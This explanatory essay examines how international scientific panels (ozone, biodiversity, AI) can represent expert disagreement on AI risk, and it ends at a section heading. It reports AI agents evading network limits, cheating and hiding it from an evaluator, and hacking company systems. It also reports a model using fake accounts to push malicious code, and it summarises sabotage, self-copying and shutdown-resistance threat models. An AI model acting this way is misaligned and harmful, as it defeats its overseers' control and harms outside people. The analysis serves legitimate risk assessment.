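# Representing deep expert disagreement in international scientific assessments of AI risk

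## The bodies that assess ozone, biodiversity and AI for governments

An international scientific assessment is a report in which appointed experts judge the state of existing research for decision-makers, without doing new research or prescribing policy. Governments have relied on such reports on the ozone layer since the late 1980s and on biodiversity since the 2010s. They now also commission them on artificial intelligence (AI), where experts disagree about whether some of the gravest dangers exist.

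The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a United Nations body of 40 experts. Its report *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, issued to governments on 21 September 2026, covers an incident at the company OpenAI. Between May and July that year, AI agents (programs that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision) bypassed network restrictions during cybersecurity training and tests. They communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No human directed the individual steps.

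In the press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel defined loss of control as a situation in which people cannot count on being able to steer an autonomous AI system, keep it within limits or shut it down. It found that stopping this incident was no assurance that humans would keep control of more capable agents. It gave no probability or date for a severe loss of control. On the worst outcomes, the panel wrote in the brief that some experts find human marginalisation or extinction plausible, others dismiss both as highly unlikely, and no reliable estimate exists (quoted in Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026, *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*).

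Members of the panel have also differed in emphasis in public. When the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) released its preliminary report in July, its co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, said that science could not currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. On the day of the September brief, another member, the Google DeepMind executive Joëlle Barral, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", as Hürriyet Daily News reported in *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*. She was responding to recent predictions of human extinction by people who had left AI companies. The two remarks are compatible, but a minister who heard both would be unsure how worried to be. Bengio distinguished what scientists know about AI risk from what they can only reasonably infer from the evidence, and said that experts still disagree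 about the inferences, according to 陈 (2026), in *AI“末日论”被联合国专家驳斥*, a report in the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*.

### Basic terms

A threat model describes who or what would cause a harm, by which steps, and under which conditions. In his statement in the September press release, Bengio gives a short one, in which loss of control needs a misaligned goal (one that conflicts with what the system's makers intended), the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. Two experts can give the same probability of disaster but hold quite different threat models, and they will then want different responses.

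Deep disagreement is disagreement that shared data do not settle, because the parties differ on causal models, on what counts as evidence or on how to frame the question. The philosopher Robert Fogelin introduced the notion in his 1985 article *The Logic of Deep Disagreements*. He argued that people can resolve a dispute by argument only if they share background beliefs and procedures, so argument cannot resolve a dispute about that background. Fogelin had moral controversies such as abortion in mind, and scientists on a panel will usually share more background than the parties to those controversies. His condition is still useful for testing whether a panel's dispute is deep, by asking whether the two sides would agree on what evidence would change their minds.

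The Hugging Face incident probably fails that test. Tucker and colleagues do not dispute what the agents did. They argue that the system worked as its makers built it, with a fixed goal, no legitimate way to reach it and weak rules. They therefore blame corporate conduct and see liability as the remedy. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI partly agreed, calling neglected cybersecurity the immediate lesson, but it was more concerned about training methods that can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. More logs from the same incident would not obviously resolve this disagreement.

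Consensus means agreement without a vote. It may mean that everyone endorses a text, or only that nobody objects enough to block it. The UN's digital library records that the General Assembly passed *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the resolution that created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, without a vote. The panel's *FAQ* describes the resolution as adopted by consensus. In its preliminary report, the panel (2026) used the word more loosely, claiming a "broad consensus" among members but adding that it expected none of them to endorse every point. Readers of an assessment therefore cannot tell from the word alone who agrees with what.

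A treaty body is the meeting of states that are parties to a treaty, or a subsidiary body of that meeting, and it receives the experts' reports. The ozone panels report to a treaty body, but the AI bodies do not.

### The ozone panels

The Montreal Protocol is the 1987 treaty under which states phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Article 6 requires the parties to review their control measures at least every four years, based on scientific, environmental, technical and economic information, and to convene panels of experts for these reviews. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) started the process in 1988 (Ozone Secretariat, *Assessment Panels*, 2004). The first meeting of the parties approved four panels and their terms of reference in 1989. Shortly after the second meeting, in 1990, the technology and economics panels merged, leaving the three panels that exist today.

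The Scientific Assessment Panel covers the state of the ozone layer and the causes of its depletion. The Environmental Effects Assessment Panel covers the effects of depletion on human health, ecosystems and materials. The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP) covers substitutes for the controlled chemicals, the technologies that use them and the costs. Each panel reports periodically to the parties, and the first five rounds were in 1989, 1991, 1994, 1998 and 2002.

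TEAP also works for the parties between rounds. It writes an annual progress report and examines requests from individual governments to keep using a banned substance, such as the fumigant methyl bromide, where they regard the use as critical. The reports listed on UNEP's *Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP)* page show how specific the questions are. In September 2025 the panel responded to a decision of the parties about emissions of HFC-23, a greenhouse gas. In May 2026 it estimated how much money the Multilateral Fund, which helps developing countries comply, will need for 2027 to 2029.

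Disagreements within TEAP, which advises the parties, tend to concern a specific question the parties are about to decide, such as whether a farmer has a workable substitute for a fumigant. Such disagreements are much easier to handle than those over an open question about the future of AI, and the ozone record should be read with that difference in mind.

Governments help choose the experts. Under terms of reference that the parties adopted in 2012, individual parties nominate candidates for TEAP and the meeting of the parties appoints them for up to four years at a time. The parties also appoint the co-chairs of the science and environmental-effects panels, and the co-chairs recruit authors from the research community. Governments do not approve any of the three panels' reports line by line.

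### IPBES

The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES) has about 150 member states. Governments founded it in 2012 and modelled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and the Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, an earlier UN-backed survey of the world's ecosystems. In its guide for authors, IPBES describes an assessment as a critical evaluation of scientific literature and other knowledge, including indigenous and local knowledge. Authors may re-analyse existing data and models but do not conduct new primary research. They are to present the level of confidence and the range of available views in an unbiased way, and their findings should be relevant to policy without prescribing it.

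The member states meet in a Plenary, which commissions each assessment, approves the summary for policymakers (the short text written for governments) and accepts the longer chapters. A Bureau handles policy and administration. The Multidisciplinary Expert Panel, a standing group of 25 experts drawn evenly from the five UN regions, is responsible for the scientific work and selects the authors.

The Expert Panel chooses from names that governments and observer organisations put forward. Under the rule in the IPBES guide, governments should have nominated 80% of the selected experts and organisations 20%. Because the percentages apply to the experts selected, nominating more people does not entitle a government to a larger share. If the resulting team lacks a discipline, a region or gender balance, the co-chairs can propose further experts under a separate procedure. Members of the Expert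 Panel or the Bureau who want to write for an assessment must first resign their posts.

IPBES also has a criterion that its authors should reflect a range of scientific, technical and socio-economic views. The UN General Assembly set no such criterion for the AI panel. It asked for outstanding expertise, an interdisciplinary perspective, and geographic and gender balance. A panel can meet all of these criteria and still have only one member among 40, or none, who holds a position common among outside experts.

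Two or sometimes three co-chairs run an IPBES assessment. Coordinating lead authors are responsible for a chapter, and lead authors write its sections. IPBES expects each co-chair to give 25 to 30% of their working time, each coordinating lead author 20% and each lead author 15%, all unpaid. Review editors check that the authors have dealt properly with comments and controversies, but under the IPBES guide they should not impose changes. The coordinating lead authors and lead authors remain responsible for the chapter's final text.

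IPBES supports work under the Convention on Biological Diversity, the main global treaty on biodiversity, and the UN Convention to Combat Desertification, but it is not an organ of either. The biodiversity convention has its own scientific subsidiary body, which considers IPBES reports among other material and advises the parties on them. Governments therefore consider a finding twice, first in the IPBES Plenary, where they approve the summary, and again in the treaty body, where they decide what to do about it. IPBES and the biodiversity convention have mostly the same members, but the United States, a founding member of IPBES, has never ratified the convention.

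### The two AI bodies

The International AI Safety Report is the older of the AI assessments. The nations that attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in the United Kingdom in November 2023 mandated it, and Bengio has chaired it from the start. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. It covers the capabilities and emerging risks of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform many different tasks, and ways of making these systems safe. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a representative to an Expert Advisory Panel for the second edition. More than 100 experts contributed. Together they had full discretion over the content, so the governments that nominated advisers could not approve or block the text.

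The UN panel has a wider remit and a firmer legal basis. The General Assembly created it in resolution 79/325 of 26 August 2025 to assess the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The Secretary-General recommends the members and the General Assembly appoints them. An open call in the autumn of 2025 drew over 2,600 applications from more than 140 countries, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 over the opposition of the United States and Paraguay, as Desmarais (2026) reported. In March the members elected Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

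The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI must submit one summary report a year to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments and other interested parties that the same resolution established. It can also write thematic briefs on subjects it chooses. The preliminary report came out on 1 July 2026, in time for the first Dialogue in Geneva, after three months in which the members met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online. The first comprehensive report will follow in 2027 and will go to the second Dialogue, in New York in May, according to the panel's page for the *Preliminary Report*.

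In its preliminary report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that it has a mandate "to document international scientific consensus and disagreements". That wording makes recording disagreement part of the panel's job, but it is the panel's own reading of its mandate. In the resolution, the General Assembly asked for evidence-based assessments that synthesise and analyse existing research, and did not mention disagreement. Critics have already complained, in Tech Policy Press's *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, that the panel smoothed its differences into a broad consensus.

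In IPBES and the IPCC, a plenary of governments sets the rules of procedure, including those for preparing and approving reports. Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the UN panel has no such plenary, and that the resolution left its working methods open because governments could not agree on them. In the talks on the panel, developing countries wanted a limited channel for government guidance and a larger part in nominations, while the Global North opposed any channel for government influence. The co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs now have to devise the rules themselves, which gives them a freedom that their counterparts at IPBES lack. They could include a procedure for contested findings from the outset.

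Oweke notes that four of the panel's 40 members work primarily for large US technology companies, and that its thematic briefs undergo less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. An IPBES assessment takes about three years, much of it spent on review. The panel issued its brief on loss of control, perhaps its most disputed subject, within about two months of the events, as an advance unedited version.

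Neither the Safety Report nor the UN panel operates under an AI treaty. The Council of Europe opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024, but neither body reports to its parties. The Global Dialogue has no power to regulate or enforce. The experts therefore face one less pressure, since no binding rule changes automatically when they revise a finding. They also lack the discipline that TEAP gets from answering precise questions set by a meeting of parties. They choose much of their own agenda, and the choice can itself become part of the dispute. Tucker and colleagues' first objection to the September brief is that the panel chose this incident and treated it as a problem of AI agents.

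The table sets out the formal position of each body.

| Body | Mandate | Who appoints | Who writes | Who is responsible for the text | Who approves it | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific Assessment Panel (ozone) | State of the ozone layer and causes of depletion | Parties appoint co-chairs, who recruit authors | Co-chairs and recruited scientists | The panel | The panel; no government approval | Parties to the Montreal Protocol |
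| Environmental Effects Assessment Panel (ozone) | Effects of depletion on health and the environment | Parties appoint co-chairs, who recruit authors | Co-chairs and recruited scientists | The panel | The panel; no government approval | Parties to the Montreal Protocol |
| Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (ozone) | Substitutes, technologies and costs; requests from the parties | Parties nominate and appoint panel members | Panel members, technical committees and task forces | The panel | The panel; no government approval | Parties to the Montreal Protocol |
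| IPBES | Knowledge on biodiversity and its contributions to people | Expert Panel selects authors: 80% government nominees, 20% from organisations | Co-chairs, coordinating lead authors and lead authors | Coordinating lead authors and lead authors | Plenary approves the summary and accepts the chapters | Member states; treaty bodies also use it |
| International AI Safety Report | Capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI | UK government chose the chair; 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated advisers (2026) | Chair, lead writers and contributing experts | Chair and experts | Chair and experts; no government approval | Governments, around the international AI summits |
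| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Secretary-General recommends; General Assembly appoints | The 40 members, with drafting support from UN staff | The panel | The panel; no UN review or approval | Global Dialogue on AI Governance; General Assembly hears updates |

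## Finding out what AI experts disagree about

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, estimates a 99% chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a comparably final loss. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks the chance is effectively zero. Severin Field contrasts the two in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts. A panel that reported only these figures would give a minister nothing to act on. The two men may disagree about what current systems can do, how a catastrophe would unfold, or how much proof a warning needs. Each possibility calls for different work from the panel, so it has to work out where they disagree before it writes about the dispute.

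### Six kinds of disagreement

Authors can also sort many disagreements among AI experts with the test for deep disagreement, which is whether both sides would accept the same observation as decisive. They should ask each side separately, about one statement at a time, and record the answers before anyone makes the observation. They should also check that both sides mean the same thing by their words. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) describes how researchers contest the concept of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly human-level ability across most tasks), including what "intelligence" and "general" mean. Two experts who disagree about when AGI will arrive may simply have different systems in mind.

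Some disputes are about facts, such as whether AI agents can do open-ended research on their own. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, report a first test in which expert reviewers rejected the papers that leading agents produced, and plan to repeat it with newer models. Someone who expects AI to automate AI research soon could accept the same test, and a clear pass would count against the sceptics. Factual disputes can still be hard to settle. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the relevant abilities are becoming harder to measure.

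In a dispute about causal mechanism, both sides agree on what happened but disagree about why. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave the model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reports in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) that the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes how the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Anthropic and the institute both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested. They disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised that they were being tested. Repeating the test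 would not help, since the newer models would be expected to behave well under either explanation. A test that the models could not tell from ordinary work might help, and both sides could probably accept its result.

Two parties disagree about the standard of evidence when they look at the same material and only one finds it sufficient. In February 2026 Anthropic argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research and development. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, saw additional non-public material and judged that the company's report did not adequately support that conclusion (METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*). One can hold METR's position without believing that the risk is high. The problem applies to loss of control in general, because there is no settled method for measuring whether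 a system might try to undermine human control, as Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Authors should ask both parties how much evidence would be enough and which side has to supply it.

Some heads of AI companies expect a century's worth of progress within a few years, while Kapoor and colleagues expect the speed of human and organisational change to slow progress down. Both sides would accept the outcome as decisive, but governments must act before it is known. For disagreements about forecasts, the practical task is therefore to find an earlier event that would lead both sides to revise their forecasts.

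Disagreements about how to frame a problem are easy to mistake for disagreements about facts. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, describe two readings of the Hugging Face incident and others like it. AI safety researchers have largely seen a crisis of alignment, with misaligned goals as the root problem, while cybersecurity practitioners have largely seen companies that neglected basic precautions. Each group can accept the other's record of what happened and still think the other is asking the wrong question. Sinha (2026) raises a similar objection about framing in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, arguing that talk of superintelligence misdirects public concern and derails policy. Estimating the probability of superintelligence would not address that objection.

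Values can divide people who agree on everything else. Skorburg (2026) reports in *Will AI Harm Us?* that Waymo's driverless cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the same roads. Kapoor and colleagues cite resistance to self-driving cars as a case where protecting the status quo hinders progress. A taxi drivers' union could accept the crash figure and still oppose the cars because it gives more weight to its members' livelihoods, so no crash statistic would settle its disagreement with Kapoor and colleagues.

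Most disputes about AI risk combine several of these kinds of disagreement, and the participants do not always know which one explains their own position. An expert may say that a particular capability test would change her mind, then find a reason to discount the result. She may be right to do so, but the panel then knows that her disagreement did not depend on the test, and can ask her again what would change her mind.

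### The main threat models

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give the best-known account of how AI could escape human control. They argue that developers make an AI system by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, not by writing goals into it. Many different sets of goals could produce the same good performance, so the goals that emerge will probably differ from the intended ones. Having more resources and staying switched on help with almost any goal, so a capable system will have a reason to resist correction whatever its goals. Once it can plan better than people can, it will hide its aims until nobody can stop it. Developers normally improve a technology by learning from its failures, but they would not survive the first serious failure of such a system.

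Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, see the events of 2026 as support for this. Groups of agents coordinated to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. These events support the early steps, in which training produces behavior nobody intended. They are weaker evidence for the later ones, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were apparently trying to find out how an evaluation was grading them, which is well short of a lasting aim to resist humans.

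Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes a less sweeping scenario. It considers a model with wide access inside an organisation and lists eight pathways to catastrophe. The model might hold back effort on safety research or sabotage it. To help later models, it might plant hidden flaws in code or corrupt training data. It might copy itself to outside computers or run unnoticed on the company's own. It might also interfere with other AI developers or with the decisions of major governments. Most of these pathways require only a system that people trust too much, not one that outthinks humanity, so an expert can dismiss the book's scenario and still take several of them seriously.

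Deliberate misuse does not require a misaligned system, because the harmful goal comes from a person. Some people want to cause mass casualties but lack the skill, and a model that can coach them through laboratory work supplies part of it. Either the developer's safeguards have to fail, or the attacker has to use a model whose files are public and whose safeguards anyone can remove. The attacker must then obtain materials, make the weapon work and release it. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, bases his case on what his company has observed. He writes that trials of how much its models help with biological weapons gave concerning results, and that the company has blocked potential attempts at such misuse (statement reprinted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report: Reading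 It For The Cybers* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous requests. Sceptics mostly dispute how much difference the coaching makes, given how much practical work remains.

In a third model, people could gradually lose influence even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. The standard version comes from *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit and colleagues. Economies and states have served human interests partly because they needed humans as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and voters. Replacing people with cheaper and better AI makes sense for each firm or ministry that does it, but as the replacements add up, institutions depend less on people and have less reason to serve them. As people lose economic power, they find it harder to win political protection,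 and the same process weakens each of their remaining means of influence.

Skorburg has a related worry, although he thinks an AI takeover is unlikely for now because current agents are much more capable than they are reliable. He expects organisations to try to close that gap by rebuilding human work around what AI does well, and he fears this more than a takeover. The unreliability of agents therefore makes him less worried about a takeover and more worried about changes to human work. A panel that asked him only for his overall level of concern about AI would not learn this.

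The fourth model concerns harm that AI systems already do. An institution buys a system that its vendor calls intelligent and trusts it more than its performance warrants. The system sorts people using poor or biased data. Those it sorts wrongly are often the least able to contest the result, while the vendor and the institution keep the savings. In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm that used nationality as a factor, and the government resigned over the affair in 2021. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that "AI" names no coherent set of technologies. In her account, grouping protein modelling, chess programs and software that claims to spot criminals from their faces under one label is part of the marketing, since the weakest systems benefit from the reputation of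 the strongest. Defenders of this model do not need to predict anything, and they often add that warnings about extinction are themselves harmful because they draw attention away from people whom AI systems are hurting now.

### The view that institutions limit the danger

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan chart views of AI on two axes, one for how seriously a person takes AI's potential to transform society and the other for how seriously they take the obstacles between a capability and its effects. They put many heads of AI companies in the corner for people who take only the potential seriously. More surprisingly, they also put some of the industry's harshest critics there, since both groups expect superintelligence to remove the obstacles. The opposite corner is for people who treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want technology to fit them. The three put themselves among the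 people who take both seriously, a group they consider small.

Some experts see AI as a normal technology. They expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years because of regulation and safety risks. These experts also want institutions to reform, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) makes the argument more fully. It compares AI to electricity and the internet, and rejects the picture of AI as a separate, potentially superintelligent species.

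Proponents of this view dispute particular steps in the four threat models but do not deny any of the models outright. They doubt that an escaped agent could turn its freedom into power over a society full of other actors. They want defences against misuse at each specific target, and they regard AI-enabled hacking as urgent. Gradual loss of influence is harder for them to answer because it would happen through the adoption they expect, only over a longer time. Slow adoption would delay it and leave time for reform.

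The incidents of 2026 exposed a weakness in Kapoor and Narayanan's argument. Obstacles to adoption restrain systems that a company has released, but the Hugging Face attack came from agents still in testing. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that they had paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They write that they had also underestimated how unevenly AI abilities develop, and so how fast hacking in particular could improve. They kept their main position, but their list of changes is unusually useful to an assessor because it shows which observations led prominent sceptics to change their views, and on which statements.

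### What studies of the experts found

Profession seems to explain little of the disagreement. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly asks several hundred computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists for forecasts, mostly about AI's progress and its effects on society. In the first rounds the experts disagreed widely, but the institute saw no systematic difference between the professions. Balancing an assessment panel by discipline may therefore not balance its views.

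Field asked 111 AI experts more directly, in his 2025 survey, how well they knew the concepts of AI safety research, what objections they had to it, and how they reacted to its arguments. Their answers fell into two clusters. One group saw AI as a tool that people can control, and the other saw it as an agent that people may not be able to control. The groups disagreed less than Yampolskiy and LeCun do, since 78% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals will seek similar means, such as resources and self-preservation. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such concepts.

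In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field takes this as a sign that gaps in knowledge shape judgements of risk. The causation could also run the other way, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. His list of concepts also came from one side of the debate, and a quiz on how long electricity took to change factories might make the most worried respondents look uninformed. His result supports the more modest conclusion that many experts who dismiss the escape model have not encountered its main argument. This is still worth checking for in a panel, since a briefing can fix it.

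Some of the apparent disagreement comes from how a question is worded. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers, in the largest study of its kind at the time. It asked some when machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans, and others when machines could fully automate every occupation. The two descriptions seem similar, but the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116. A panel that polls its own members should try at least two wordings before concluding that they agree or disagree.

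The closest study of the dispute itself is older and followed a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute. The tournament revealed large differences over AI risk between specialists and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate prediction on many subjects. In April and May 2023, the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a project in which opponents jointly investigate why they disagree. Its 2024 report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describes two groups of eleven participants. The concerned group, all specialists, gave a median chance of about 20% that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, debated online and by video, and looked for cruxes.

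A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on a larger question. The institute wanted cruxes that would resolve by 2030, and ranked them by how much participants expected the answers to shift their forecasts for 2100. It is hard for a question to score highly on this measure. Suppose a sceptic gives catastrophe a 1% chance. She thinks a certain warning event is 5% likely by 2030, and would raise her estimate to 10% if it happened. To be consistent, she must lower her estimate to about 0.53% if it doesn't happen, because 5% of 10 plus 95% of 0.53 is about 1. Her expected shift is then 0.05 × 9 plus 0.95 × 0.47, or about 0.9 percentage points, even though the event would multiply her estimate by ten.

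The real cruxes had a similarly small effect. One of the strongest was whether METR or a similar organisation would find, before 2030, that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown without human help. Participants' forecasts implied that learning the answer would narrow the roughly 20-point gap between the groups by about one point. The discussions did not move either group substantially towards the other.

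The institute found little sign that the groups disagreed because of poor engagement or misunderstanding. Differences in near-term expectations explained only a small part of the gap. More of it came from differences in longer-run expectations and in general outlook, including how far to trust a long theoretical argument over the record of how rarely such things happen. When the institute asked about a wider range of severe harms from AI over the next thousand years, the median estimate was 40% among the concerned and 30% among the sceptics. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) rightly emphasises this result, because it means that many of the sceptics thought AI could do serious harm, but that the harm would take much longer to arrive or would stop short of extinction.

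The study's organisers chose people for their disagreement, so the groups do not represent experts in general. Since all the concerned participants were specialists and most sceptics were not, the study cannot separate the effect of expertise from the effect of worry. The journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025), has a subtitle about "the limits of adversarial collaboration". An assessment panel is unlikely to do better at changing minds in a few meetings, but it can copy the part of the study that worked, which was finding out what the dispute is not about.

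Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), who are part of the debate, argue in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and AI 2027, a widely read scenario of very rapid AI progress. They also argue that people committed to one worldview struggle to understand another. Their explanation fits the institute's findings. The people who write an assessment have worldviews too, so they should let each side check the description of its own position.

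### Agreeing that risk is low for different reasons

Experts can also agree on a conclusion and disagree about almost all the reasoning behind it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR in October 2026, examined Anthropic's claim that catastrophic risk from misalignment in its models was low as of July. The company's previous report had rated this risk "very low".

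Anthropic's argument is a chain of eight claims. The first is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight used to evaluate and restrain them. Much of the rest depends on this claim, because if models cannot hide what they do, finding no severe misalignment in tests and monitoring is good evidence that there is none. Anthropic then argues that the misalignment it knows of would do little harm. It also argues that severe misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice if it affects all of a model's behaviour, and would do little expected harm if it appears only in certain contexts. Anthropic adds that it would probably catch most harmful attempts in time.

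METR's best guess was also that the risk was low. But Jurkovic and colleagues attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and much less to alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. After seeing examples in the internal version of the report, they thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

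The two positions overlap somewhat, since Anthropic's first claim is about what its models cannot do. But they have different implications for the next model. If alignment training and monitoring keep the risk low, they may continue to do so as capabilities grow, whereas if limited capability keeps it low, the risk has to be reassessed for every stronger model. A panel that wrote "the company and its external reviewer agree that the risk is low" would be accurate but would mislead a government deciding whether to rely on the finding for another year.

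One plausible crux is whether Anthropic's oversight would catch a model that was trying to hide its misbehaviour. The company has deliberately trained models to misbehave and found their conduct easy to spot, though after the Hugging Face incident it became less sure that this means its oversight would catch other models. It also says its argument could fail if models have stronger covert capabilities than it believes. Tests in which outsiders design hidden misbehaviour and Anthropic's monitors have to find it would provide evidence relevant to both positions.

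METR's limited access makes this case weaker evidence. Its October review was relatively light and drew only on the internal risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but made no redactions. In November METR published work on automated research based on much more non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. An international panel would often have less access than METR, and may have to report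 that two parties disagree about material it has not seen.

### One dispute in five parts

The dispute over the 2026 incidents can serve as a worked example. One disputed statement is that humans are likely to lose control of AI agents, with catastrophic results, unless developers stop or slow down. Yudkowsky and colleagues accept this statement and want development to stop. Kapoor and Narayanan reject it. The table breaks it into five sub-claims, all of which must be true for the statement to be true.

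| Sub-claim | Yudkowsky and colleagues | Kapoor and Narayanan | Kind of disagreement | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. In 2026, agents broke out of their limits with no human directing each step | Accept | Accept | None | Logs and outside investigations, which both accept |
| 2. The cause lies in how companies train AI, so better security would not have been enough | Accept; training yields goals nobody chose | Reject in part; alignment did fail, but known control methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack | Causal mechanism | Whether such incidents continue at developers that apply the known methods |
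| 3. Agents will outgrow the methods for controlling them | Accept | Doubt it, if companies and governments invest enough in control | Forecast | How well controls hold against each new generation of models |
| 4. An agent outside human control could bring about a catastrophe | Accept; a capable enough system would find a way | Reject as a general rule; want evidence for each specific route, such as cyberattack | Causal mechanism and standard of evidence | No observation that both accept, short of the catastrophe |
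| 5. Stopping or slowing development is the right response | Accept; want a halt | Prefer liability, better control and standards for how companies govern themselves | Values, and the answers to 3 and 4 | Partly 3 and 4; the rest is a political choice |

The parties begin to disagree at the second sub-claim. Evidence could narrow their disagreement on the second and third, but not on the fourth. Kapoor and Narayanan think the incidents support what they call the continuity hypothesis, because the misbehaving agents came to public notice while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. If they are right, society will get warnings and can react to them. In the escape model, a system that could win would wait and leave no such traces, so the clumsiness of the 2026 agents is weak evidence about later ones. Neither a year without incidents nor a year full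 of small ones would count against either side.

At that point, a panel can still narrow the gap by asking both sides to say in advance how an intermediate event would change their views. One such event would be an agent keeping itself running for weeks on computers outside its developer's control, paid for with money it obtained itself. Kapoor and Narayanan would have to say whether that counts as one more specific risk to defend against or as evidence for the general rule. Yudkowsky and colleagues would have to say how many years of capable agents without such a case would lead them to lower their estimate. If either side says the event would not change its view, the panel can record that too, so that governments know that waiting for more incidents will not produce agreement.

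## Setting out rival explanations of the same evidence

In the 1980s, scientists disagreed about what was causing ozone loss over Antarctica, and observations settled the dispute in less than three years. In May 1985, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. Bhartia and McPeters (2018) call the discovery a "black swan", a rare and consequential event that takes a field by surprise. Satellite records soon confirmed the loss, and scientists turned to arguing about its cause. They still had at least three competing theories when research aircraft began flying over Antarctica in August 1987, according to *Narratives* (2017), a page of recollections from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA).

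### Chlorine, air movements or the sun

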